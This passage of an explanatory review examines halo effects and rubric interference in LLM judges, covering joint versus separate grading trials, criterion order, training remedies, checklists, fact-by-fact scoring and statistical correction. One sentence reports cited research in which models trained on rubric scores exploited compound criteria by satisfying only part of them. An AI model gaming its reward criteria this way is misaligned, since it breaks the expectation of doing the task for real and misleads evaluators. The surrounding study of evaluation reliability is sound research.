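Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran the largest of the three trials. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including English and Yoruba. For each pair, a trained annotator judged which answer was better, or whether they tied, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve LLM judges then made the same judgments in four ways, grading the dimensions jointly or separately, with or without a rationale before each verdict.

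The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of a judge's scores for identifying each of the three labels (A, B and tie), so rare labels count as much as common ones. The maximum is 100, and the best of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4 in joint grading without rationales.

Separate calls lowered the average by only 0.2 points without rationales, but with rationales they lowered it by 3.0 points and all twelve judges did worse. Because every judge did worse, the loss with rationales is unlikely to be chance, although each judge graded every pair only once in each condition.

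About half of the 3.0-point disadvantage of separate calls with rationales arose because rationales raised joint grading scores, by 1.4 points on average. This gain came from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict. Rationales raised their scores by 7.0 points, partly by making more of their verdicts readable. Going by the published averages, the other nine judges lost about half a point. The disadvantage may therefore be smaller than 3.0 points for a judge that follows instructions reliably.

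The other half arose because rationales made separate grading 1.5 points worse. The loss was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points, and close to zero for naturalness and overall quality. Ties may partly explain this. The annotators declared a tie on truthfulness for 72 per cent of the pairs, and the judges chose ties far less often than people did. Rationales were twice as long in separate calls (65 words against 33), and a judge that writes a long comparison of two truthful answers may pick a winner based on a trivial difference. But safety had even more ties, at 95 per cent, and the loss there was only 1.7 points.

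The choice of prompts may have favoured joint grading. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of the joint prompt and chose one for each language based on how well it worked. They then adapted that version for separate calls without testing alternatives. This could have made separate grading less accurate, though it probably doesn't account for the whole 3.0-point difference.

The labels may favour joint grading too. Each annotator judged all five criteria for a pair in one sitting and wrote a reason for each. If an annotator's view of one criterion influenced the others, a joint judge with the same bias would match the labels better than a judge without it. Annotators preferred different answers on different specific criteria in only 10 per cent of the pairs. A halo effect might explain this, but so might the many ties, which leave few chances for a conflict.

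### Why the three trials can disagree

The essay trial measured correlation between scores, the CorrGap trial measured the loss of accuracy on discordant answers, and PRIMEAPE measured agreement with people on all its pairs. A change in the grading design can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

The invented judge, which reports correctness as 0.7c + 0.3f, illustrates this. Suppose separate calls halve its halo, so that it reports 0.85c + 0.15f, but also add random error with a variance of 0.4. The correlation between its correctness and fluency scores then falls from 0.61 to 0.37, which would look like a large improvement on a measure like the essay trial's. But its correlation with true correctness also falls, from 0.94 to 0.81, because the random error does more harm than the halo did.

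Errors in the annotators' labels can also hide a real improvement. If grading each dimension in a separate call removes a halo effect that the judge shared with the annotators, the judge will agree with them less and look worse on a measure like PRIMEAPE's.

Researchers could avoid both problems by polishing the prose of a false answer and comparing how much its correctness score rises under joint and separate grading, but none of the three trials did this.

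### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the rubric

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model's verdicts when it graded all criteria together with its verdicts when it graded each one separately. Qwen3 32B judged whether answers in medical conversations from HealthBench met each of up to ten criteria. Its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36 per cent of the answers.

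That figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because one changed verdict makes the whole answer count as a mismatch. On single criteria, the two designs agreed 88.7 per cent of the time, so about one verdict in nine changed. If an answer has eight or nine criteria and the changes are random, full agreement drops to roughly 36 per cent. The test set also seems to have held only about 50 conversations, so the 36 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points.

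Random variation can't explain the difference, though. When the models repeated an evaluation with a different random seed, at least 98 per cent of their verdicts stayed the same. At that rate, about 84 per cent of the full sets of verdicts would match. The other criteria in the prompt therefore affect the verdicts.

Three further tests support this. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3 32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points when it graded two criteria together and 0.36 points when it graded eight. Changing the order of the criteria also changed scores, as did adding criteria from unrelated conversations. With those extra criteria present, Qwen3 32B kept all its scores unchanged for only 20 per cent of the answers, although a judge should find such criteria easy to ignore.

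These tests show that verdicts depend on their context, but not that joint grading makes them more alike. Joint scores could differ from separate ones because a halo pulls an answer's scores together or because a contrast between criteria pushes them apart. For example, when Qwen3 14B graded an answer about business ethics, it gave 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when grading them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when grading them jointly, which is the opposite of a halo effect.

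The study also gives little reason to prefer one design for accuracy. It used GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench as a reference. Qwen3 32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0 per cent of criteria when grading them separately and 81.5 per cent when grading them jointly. But the smaller Qwen3 8B agreed more often when grading jointly, at 77.3 per cent compared with 72.9 per cent separately. A language model is also a weak reference for this purpose, because its own verdicts may show a halo effect.

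### Training a joint judge to match its separate verdicts

The same study proposes a remedy called SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment). It trains a judge to grade all the criteria in one call as it would have graded them separately. The training needs no human labels, because the judge's own separate analyses serve as the target. Each training step goes like this:

1. The judge grades an answer on the whole rubric, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion. The program shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.
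2. The program splits the reply into the analysis for each criterion and the remaining text, which consists of verdicts and formatting.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, receives each analysis with a prompt that contains only the matching criterion. At each point in the analysis, the teacher calculates how probable every possible next word-piece would be.
4. Training adjusts the judge so that its own probabilities, calculated with all the criteria in view, move closer to the teacher's.
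5. For the verdicts and formatting, the teacher sees the whole rubric too. This keeps the judge from losing the format of a joint reply.
6. The teacher then moves a thousandth of the way towards the updated judge, which keeps the target stable.

The quantity that training reduces is

L = L_distill + 0.4 L_preserve

L_distill is the average difference between the judge's and the teacher's probabilities in the analyses (step 4), and L_preserve is the same kind of difference for the verdicts and formatting (step 5). SARA therefore changes the analysis and relies on the verdict to change as a result, rather than directly training the judge to give the separate verdict.

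The table shows the percentage of answers whose joint verdicts all matched the separate ones, before and after training. FLASK is a set of general instructions with three criteria for each answer.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 22 to 34 | 22 to 59 | 41 to 52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 34 to 38 | 23 to 52 | 41 to 55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36 to 36 | 25 to 42 | 41 to 59 |
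| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 to 18 | 12 to 34 | 24 to 41 |

Training made the judges much more consistent on ResearchQA and FLASK, but Qwen3 32B did not improve on HealthBench. The study attributes this to the model's high starting point and to the yes/no verdicts, which give a coarser signal than scores. Some of the benefit carried over to new material. After training on ResearchQA alone, Qwen3 14B agreed with its separate scores on 82 per cent of single FLASK criteria, up from 72 per cent.

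A simpler method worked about as well by this measure. The researchers joined the judge's separate replies into one long reply and trained Qwen3 14B to reproduce it. Full agreement on ResearchQA reached 54 per cent, against 52 for SARA. But the simpler method moved the judge's verdicts further from those of the original model, in both joint and separate grading.

After training, the model also changed in how it used attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. While analysing the second criterion, it had given 17 per cent of its attention to its analysis of the first, and this fell to 5 per cent after training. Attention to the earlier analysis is the route that the anchoring argument describes. However, the measurement covers only ten answers, and attention to a passage does not prove that the passage affected the verdict.

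More consistent verdicts were not always better. On HealthBench, the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 72.6 to 75.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed for the two larger Qwen models, and fell from 77.3 to 73.1 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B's separate verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1 less often than its joint ones, so training it to imitate the separate verdicts lowered the joint verdicts' agreement.

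This points to the main risk of using SARA to remedy a halo effect. If a judge marks down grammar because of a false statement even in separate calls, as GPT-3.5 did, SARA will train it to do the same in joint calls. According to the study, separate verdicts can be wrong, and related criteria may sometimes provide useful context, which SARA can't distinguish from interference.

### The order of the criteria

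In joint grading, a criterion's position in the list can also change its score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models grade stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. The researchers rotated and reversed the list so that every criterion appeared equally often in every position. The models gave scores from 1 to 5, with no rationales.

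Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, one for each combination of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the kind of text. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5 9B on news summaries. In Kim's study, human essay markers' scores differed only slightly between fixed and random orders.

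An order effect is a halo only if the shift in scores depends on how good the story was in other respects. If a judge gives every story 0.5 points less for coherence when coherence comes last, the judge is grading more severely at that position. This makes scores from different prompts hard to compare, but it does not mean that the quality of the plot influenced the coherence score.

Xu and colleagues found that averaging scores over different orders sometimes brought them closer to human scores than repeating a single fixed order the same number of times. The improvement was significant in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and text type. It was largest for GPT-OSS-20B on stories, where the correlation with human scores rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

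Grading each criterion in a separate call prevents errors caused by the order of the criteria, but the order of the score levels can still affect the result. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the judges score one criterion at a time from a shuffled list describing the five score levels. Judges unaffected by order would have chosen each position in the list 20 per cent of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent.

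### Conflicts that judges miss even in separate calls

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested how well separate calls work when the criteria conflict. They used pairs of answers to questions about images, such as a creative description with an invented detail and a plain but accurate one. The annotators and the 25 models judged one criterion at a time.

The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, chose the right answer on every criterion for 32.8 per cent of the open-ended questions and 53.2 per cent of the reasoning problems. These figures are low partly because a judge had to get every criterion right. On open-ended questions, o4-mini was right on about 70 per cent of single criteria. With an average of 3.3 criteria per question, it would get every criterion right on about 30 per cent of questions if its mistakes were independent. The researchers had also removed pairs on which three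 strong judges agreed about overall quality, so the questions were harder than usual.

Halo is easier to detect in pairs where people preferred one answer on at least one criterion and the other answer on another. Of the 299 open-ended pairs, 206 were of this kind, and o4-mini chose the same answer on every criterion in 35 per cent of those 206. A strong general impression would produce this pattern even when each criterion is graded in a separate call, but so would an ordinary mistake on the one criterion where the other answer was better.

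The weaker judges varied widely. Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose the same answer on every criterion for 64 per cent of the conflicting open-ended pairs. UnifiedReward, a version of that model trained further as a judge, did so for 84 per cent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on single overall preferences does not teach a judge to separate criteria. But R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, did better than the original, at 54 per cent. The judges graded each criterion in a separate call, so these results can't show whether joint grading would have been worse.

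### The cost of separate calls

For 1,000 answers and 10 criteria, the number of calls depends on the design:

| Design | Calls |
|---|---|
| All 10 criteria in one call | 1,000 |
| All 10 criteria, averaged over 3 random orders | 3,000 |
| One criterion per call | 10,000 |
| All 10 criteria, averaged over 20 balanced orders | 20,000 |

A judge trained with SARA would still need only 1,000 calls after training. Fully balancing the order, as in Xu and colleagues' main comparison, takes two orders per criterion, and therefore twice as many calls as grading the criteria separately. A few random orders require far fewer calls.

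Grading ten criteria in separate calls costs less than ten times as much as grading them in one call, because the judge writes the same amount either way. Suppose the instructions and the answer take up 1,000 tokens, each criterion takes 50, and each verdict and its reason take another 50. A single call that covers all ten criteria reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500. Ten separate calls read 10,500 tokens and write 500. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, separate grading costs about 3.3 times as much.

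The increase in cost was smaller still in a comparison from September 2026. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran three LLM judges on nine sets of answers, first with one criterion per call and eight days later with the whole rubric, about five criteria per answer, in a single call. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the ratio was 1.2 based on the amounts billed and roughly 1.5 at list prices. The two ratios differ because the service that relayed the requests charged different mark-ups on the two runs.

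The study's main conclusions were the same whether the LLM judges graded each dimension in a separate call or the whole rubric in one call. The decision model Jev differed significantly in accuracy from the LLM judges in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in 7 of 27 with whole-rubric calls. In both designs, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets that used graded scales. Separate calls therefore did not stop different judges from departing from the human labels in similar ways. However, the study tested whether Jev could replace an LLM judge, and these comparisons do not directly test for halo effects.

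## Trials of checklists, fact checks, tighter definitions and statistical correction

A halo effect has little influence when graders score an answer fact by fact, but this works only for dimensions that can be divided into checkable claims, such as correctness. Yes/no checklists have had mixed results, and telling a judge to ignore other dimensions has barely helped. Deleting irrelevant remarks from a judge's rationale removes a small part of the effect. Statistical correction can make a halo worse if all the graders share it.

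### Instructions to ignore other dimensions

Li and Chaturvedi gave three judges a prompt that defined the dimension to score, defined the other dimensions, and told the judge not to base its score on them. The average CorrGap hardly changed, going from 18.3 to 18.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 16.1 to 16.3 for Gemma 3 27B, and from 16.4 to 16.1 for Qwen3 32B. For news summaries, the gap grew slightly with all three judges. Qwen's agreement with people on review summaries fell from 0.376 to 0.260.

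A stricter rubric worked much better for one safety judge. Zhou, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 300 harmful replies under two rubrics, first as written and then with a short refusal added to the front of each. The refusal changed 19.9 per cent of the judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" under a general rubric, but only 1.7 per cent under a stricter one. Three additions that affected only the tone, such as a disclaimer, changed 2.4 to 4.8 per cent of verdicts under the general rubric and at most 0.3 per cent under the stricter one.

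The stricter rubric's instruction to ignore tone can't fully explain the result, because the general rubric also told the judge to rate content rather than tone. It even warned about replies that begin with a refusal and then supply harmful detail. So in both trials, a warning about irrelevant features was not enough.

The stricter rubric also narrowed the question to whether the reply contained specific, convincing and usable harmful content. Under the general rubric, the judge first decided whether the reply refused, which may have drawn attention to the misleading sentence. Li and Chaturvedi's judges had to score a broad quality, such as the selection of important content, from 1 to 5, and a list of things to ignore doesn't help a judge decide between a 2 and a 3.

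The two trials also used different measures. Zhou, Ye and colleagues counted reactions to one planted feature, whereas CorrGap reflects any loss of accuracy on discordant texts, so a rubric that fixed one known weakness might hardly change CorrGap.

Some evidence suggests that the stricter rubric did not just make the judge more likely to call any response unsafe. When the researchers added alarming text to 300 genuine refusals, the judge wrongly changed 1.1 to 2.3 per cent of its verdicts under the stricter rubric, compared with 0.4 to 1.9 per cent under the general one. However, they compared the rubrics on only one model, which was small.

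*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that a judge's strictness depends more on the content of the rubric than on the choice of judge model. But a stricter rubric doesn't necessarily reduce halo, because it could lower every correctness score while fluency still influences those scores as much as before. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 marked down the grammar of false statements even when it was given detailed definitions.

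### Fact-by-fact scoring

FactScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces one judgement of correctness with many small ones. A language model splits the text into claims, and the score is the share of claims that a source supports. FactScore had no significant gap in the validation of CorrGap.

Suppose a chatbot gives this advice about toothache: "Paracetamol relieves pain and brings down a fever. Leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than 8 grams a day. An overdose can damage the liver." The reply contains five claims:

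| Claim | Supported by a medical reference? |
|---|---|
| Paracetamol relieves pain | Yes |
| Paracetamol brings down a fever | Yes |
| Doses should be at least four hours apart | Yes |
| The daily maximum is 8 grams | No |
| An overdose can damage the liver | Yes |

The score is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. If an editor makes the prose warmer and smoother without changing the claims, the score should stay the same. Fluency can still affect it if clumsy wording leads the model to extract the wrong claim, or if polished wording leads it to accept a false one. But if the polish made the model accept the false 8-gram figure one time in ten, the average score would rise only to 0.82. The checker also has the reference, so it doesn't need to infer the limit from the reply's tone.

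A score of 0.80 is still strange for advice that could cause liver failure. The method counts every claim equally, so a dangerous dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date. If the chatbot adds five true but trivial claims, such as that paracetamol comes in tablets, its score rises to 0.90. A reply that says only that paracetamol relieves pain gets a perfect score. To fix these problems, a developer would have to give the dose more weight, or fail any reply with a dangerous error, and score completeness separately.

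### Yes/no checklists

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of small judgements to other dimensions. People write seed questions for each dimension, and an LLM judge answers a list of yes/no questions, which are combined into a score. The method was designed to address poor agreement between LLM judges that use rating scales, rather than halo effects. In tests with 12 judge models, the scores correlated strongly with human judgements, but a strong overall correlation does not rule out a halo effect.

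Li and Chaturvedi tested CheckEval for a halo effect on two of their four kinds of text. The table gives each judge model's CorrGap when it wrote an analysis and gave a score, and when it used a checklist.

| Judge | News summaries, usual method | News summaries, checklist | Conversational replies, usual method | Conversational replies, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 25.3 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
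| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3 | 22.5 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.3 | 24.7 | 10.1 | 14.0 |

The checklist reduced the gap for news summaries, but because the judges' agreement with people fell more on the other summaries than on the discordant ones. A remedy for halo should help most on discordant summaries, yet agreement on them fell from 0.299 to 0.270 for Llama and from 0.292 to 0.229 for Gemma, and hardly changed for Qwen. For conversational replies, the checklist increased the gap, and agreement on the discordant replies fell by about 0.10 for every judge.

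*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists do not always improve LLM evaluations. The checklist items it classed as negative often overlapped with items people had written, so a question can look sensible and still not help. The study used two English datasets, one for comparing answers and one for scoring them.

The dimension probably matters. Chen and colleagues note that yes/no criteria most naturally suit factual accuracy and instruction following, where each item has an answer that a grader can check.

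Warmth is much harder to split into checklist items. A checklist could include whether the reply acknowledges the person's pain and whether it offers further help, but a cold reply such as "I acknowledge your pain. Further help is available" would pass both. So would a chatbot that opens every reply with the same sympathetic template. "Does the reply sound caring?" is closer to what warmth means, but it is the original rating with fewer options, and a general impression can influence the answer just as easily.

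Coherence is hard to break into separate checks for a different reason. It depends on how the sentences fit together, and splitting the text into individual claims removes that information. Fluency can be partly checked, since a grader can count spelling mistakes but not awkwardness.

A badly written item can also bring back the problem the checklist was meant to solve. If an item says that the reply "states the daily limit clearly and correctly", a judge has to decide how to score a limit that is clear but wrong. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* cites research in which models trained on rubric scores exploited such compound criteria by satisfying only part of them. Splitting the item in two would avoid this, but separate items can still influence each other if the judge answers them all in one call, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found with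 medical criteria.

### Editing the rationale

Li and Chaturvedi's own remedy, DimCheck, starts from the observation that judges often mention irrelevant qualities in their rationales. It works like this:

1. The judge writes a rationale and a score for one dimension, such as relevance.
2. The same language model, now acting as an editor, receives the rationale and the definitions of relevance and one other dimension, such as fluency. It deletes any remark that concerns fluency but not relevance, and adds nothing.
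3. The editor repeats this for each of the other dimensions. If a deletion would leave the rationale empty, the program ignores that deletion.
4. If the rationale has changed, the judge gives a new score based on the text and the edited rationale. Otherwise the first score stands.

In one example, Qwen3 32B gave a story a 2 for relevance to a prompt about a mysterious woman in blue. Its rationale included a complaint that the story jumped between disjointed events, which is a matter of coherence. The editor deleted that complaint but kept the criticism that the story never explained why the woman kept appearing. The new score was 3, the same as the human score.

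The table shows the average CorrGap with DimCheck and with two simpler remedies. In one, the judge graded each text five times, and the most common score became the final score. In the other, the judge reviewed its own evaluation for the influence of other dimensions.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| Most common of five scores | 18.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
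| Judge reviews its own evaluation | 18.7 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| DimCheck | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

Averaging repeated grades cancels random errors but doesn't remove a halo effect, which shifts the score in the same direction each time. Having the judges review their own grades barely changed the gap and lowered all three judges' agreement with people. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study were no better at noticing that their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings.

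DimCheck reduced the gap for all three judges by only 10 to 15 per cent, leaving it far above the 5 to 7 points expected without a halo. Overall agreement with people stayed almost the same. Agreement on discordant texts rose by 0.009 to 0.014, which accounts for roughly half to three-quarters of the reduction in the gap. The rest came from slightly lower agreement on the other texts.

The editing seems to work reasonably well. Annotators compared 60 pairs of rationales, 20 for each model. DimCheck had flagged only one rationale in each pair as containing irrelevant remarks. The majority agreed with DimCheck on 95 per cent of the pairs for Llama and 85 per cent for each of the other two models. These figures are imprecise because the samples are small, and the annotators did not check whether the editor had deleted the right sentences.

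DimCheck changed 56 to 84 per cent of the rationales, depending on the model, but re-scoring changed only 8 to 10 per cent of the scores. The irrelevant remarks may often not have produced the original scores. The judge also rereads the whole text before re-scoring, so clumsy prose can still lower a relevance score after the editor has deleted every mention of it from the rationale.

The details of the editing prompt mattered a little. Averaged over the three models, the gap was 14.8 with the full method and 15.8 when the editor handled all the other dimensions in one step. It was 16.2 when the editor had no definitions of the other dimensions and was just told to delete anything irrelevant.

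DimCheck is also slow. Grading the 1,600 news summaries with Llama took about 20 minutes on four graphics processors, and editing the rationales took another 120 minutes. A smaller model trained to do the editing in one step needed about 20 minutes on one processor and worked nearly as well. The method can't help a judge that gives scores without a rationale.

### Training and guidelines for human graders

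In Pulakos's experiment, training people to rate accurately made their ratings more accurate, but training them to avoid halo did not. For AI answers, accuracy training might consist of practice on answers that are strong on one dimension and weak on another. Trainees would score the pleasant paracetamol reply and then learn why it deserves a 1 for correctness and a 4 for fluency. They would also need practice on answers that are good on both dimensions, or they might learn that the two scores should always differ.

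Guidelines can settle in advance how annotators should score an answer that is useful but harmful. The guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, tell annotators to ignore safety when they rate helpfulness from 0 to 3. A detailed answer should get a fairly high score even if it raises ethical concerns, and a bare refusal should get 0. However, the guidelines also make length part of helpfulness by ruling out a high score for a brief answer, so even an annotator with no halo effect would mark down a short answer that fully solves the problem.

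### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an early method for training a language model on human feedback, annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The approach came from an earlier project, *BeaverTails* (2023). In its first two weeks, annotators assessed safety and ranked the answers in a single stage. They disagreed so much about harmlessness that a large part of the rankings was unusable. *BeaverTails* credits a later two-stage process as a significant reason its data improved.

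Dai and colleagues compared their separate rankings of helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference for the same kind of answers. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, but 61.65 per cent on the overall preference. Researchers checked a tenth of the data and approved at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements and fewer than 80 per cent of the overall ones.

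These figures show that the separate questions were easier to answer consistently, but not that they reduced a halo. Two people who judge each quality identically may still prefer different answers overall because one cares more about safety. Separate questions remove that source of disagreement even if a halo affects both rankings. The same annotators also ranked both qualities, so their impression of one could still influence how they ranked the other.

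Keeping the judgements separate also changed how the model learned. One model learned a helpfulness reward from the rankings, and another learned a cost that is above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones. Training then lowered the quantity

L = −R + λ(C + d)

Here R is the average reward, C is the average cost and d sets how strict the safety limit is. The weight λ rises while C + d is above zero, so harm counts for more when the model is too harmful. If annotators rated dangerous answers as safe because they were well written, the cost model could learn to give such answers a cost below zero, and a larger λ would then reward them.

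After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test questions had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Training on the single overall preference improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than a round of Safe RLHF did. This difference can't be attributed to the separate judgements alone, because the training method differed too. When Dai and colleagues kept the separate judgements but fixed the weight on harm (λ) in advance, the results were also worse than when the weight was adjustable.

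### Crowdworkers who score one criterion at a time

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) tested more directly whether joint grading makes people's scores more alike. Crowdworkers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality, with either one criterion per task or all five at once.

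Average scores were nearly the same in both designs, but joint grading brought each worker's scores for a text closer together, as a halo effect would. The variance of those scores across criteria was 37 per cent lower for reviews (0.338 against 0.538) and 28 per cent lower for profiles (0.404 against 0.558).

Other differences between the tasks may explain part of this result. Workers gave more 3s and 4s when they rated everything at once, and their scores varied less from one text to another, which suggests central tendency (avoiding the ends of the scale). A worker earned $0.05 for rating all five criteria together but $0.10 for rating them in five separate tasks, so they may have taken less care when grading jointly. Workers also did the separate tasks on different days, which adds random differences between a worker's scores.

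### Correcting for an impression

Ito and Kashima then tried to remove the carry-over between criteria with a statistical model, which would save the cost of separate tasks. In their full model, a worker's score for a text on one criterion is

score = μ + q + c + error

The term μ is this worker's impression of this text, which equals the text's overall quality plus the worker's leniency plus a random deviation. The term q is how much better or worse the text is on this criterion than overall, and c is how generously people score the criterion.

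The deviation in μ corrects for a halo. Suppose nine workers give a review about 3 on every criterion, and a tenth worker, who scores other reviews normally, gives it 5 on all five criteria. A model without the deviation treats the 5s as five separate pieces of evidence that the review is good. Ito and Kashima's model can attribute them to one favourable impression, so they count for much less. But if all ten workers share that impression, the model will count it as real quality.

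Ito and Kashima tested the model by giving it joint ratings from 5 to 10 workers and comparing its estimates with the average of 100 ratings from the separate tasks. The full model estimated overall quality better than the basic one at every number of workers for reviews, and at all but one for profiles. With ten workers, the correlation with that average was 0.602 for the full model and 0.314 for the basic one on reviews, and 0.822 and 0.736 on profiles.

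The results were much less reliable for the four specific criteria, where a remedy for halo matters most. The full model beat the basic one in 16 of 24 comparisons on the reviews but only 9 of 24 on the profiles. With seven workers, it did worse than the basic model on every criterion for the reviews. The workers came from pools of only 19 and 23 people, and Ito and Kashima did not compare their models with a plain average of the scores.

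### Using one dimension to estimate another

Other statistical models make use of the correlation between dimensions. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combines the scores of several LLM judges without any human scores. For each judge and dimension, the model has

P(score ≥ k) = σ(αθ − β_k)

The answer's quality on the dimension is θ. The judge's reliability is α, which is near zero for a judge that scores at random. The thresholds β_k are low for a lenient judge. AGORA also estimates a table R of the correlations between the qualities. If the estimated correlation between coherence and relevance is positive, a high coherence score raises the estimate of relevance.

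Ahn tested the method on 100 random groups of five judges. The table shows how well the combined scores correlated with human scores as Ahn added parts of the model.

| Method | 50 news summaries | 1,600 news summaries | 50 conversational replies | 360 conversational replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .518 | .543 | .715 | .703 |
| Correction for each judge's use of the scale | .527 | .551 | .713 | .703 |
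| Reliability added | .540 | .564 | .723 | .718 |
| Correlation between dimensions added | .545 | .568 | .728 | .729 |

The correlation between dimensions added only 0.004 to 0.011. We should expect a small gain unless the ratings are very noisy. Suppose the true correlation between correctness and fluency is 0.61 and the ratings contain as much random error as real variation. Using the fluency ratings as well would raise the accuracy of the correctness estimates only from 0.71 to 0.74. With a true correlation of 0.30, the gain would be less than 0.01.

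Borrowing information from other dimensions does harm when the correlation between them comes from a halo. The invented judge's halo raised the correlation between its scores from 0.30 to 0.61. If five judges shared this halo, their scores would consistently show a correlation of 0.61, and a model like AGORA could not separate out the half or so that came from the judges.

Take the answer that was wrong but fluent, with a true correctness of −2 and a fluency of +2. The halo has already raised its reported correctness to −0.8, which is 0.95 standard deviations below average. With noisy ratings like those above, a model that treats the dimensions separately moves this estimate halfway to the average, to −0.48. A model that has learned the correlation of 0.61 also uses the fluency score and arrives at

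0.45 × (−0.95) + 0.17 × 2 = −0.09

A badly wrong answer now looks almost average because the halo effect is counted twice, once in the judges' scores and again in the correlation the model learned from them.

Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share. It may also pick up halos that differ between judges, because it has no term for one judge's impression of an answer and treats a judge's errors on different dimensions as independent. Better agreement with human scores doesn't rule this out, because those scores may contain a similar halo.

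A safer version would take the correlations from a source other than the judges' scores. A developer could take a sample of answers, have different people score each dimension, or check correctness fact by fact, and fix R at the resulting correlations. With a correlation of 0.30 instead of 0.61, the estimate for the wrong but fluent answer would be about −0.31, which is still too high because the judges' own scores still contain the halo.
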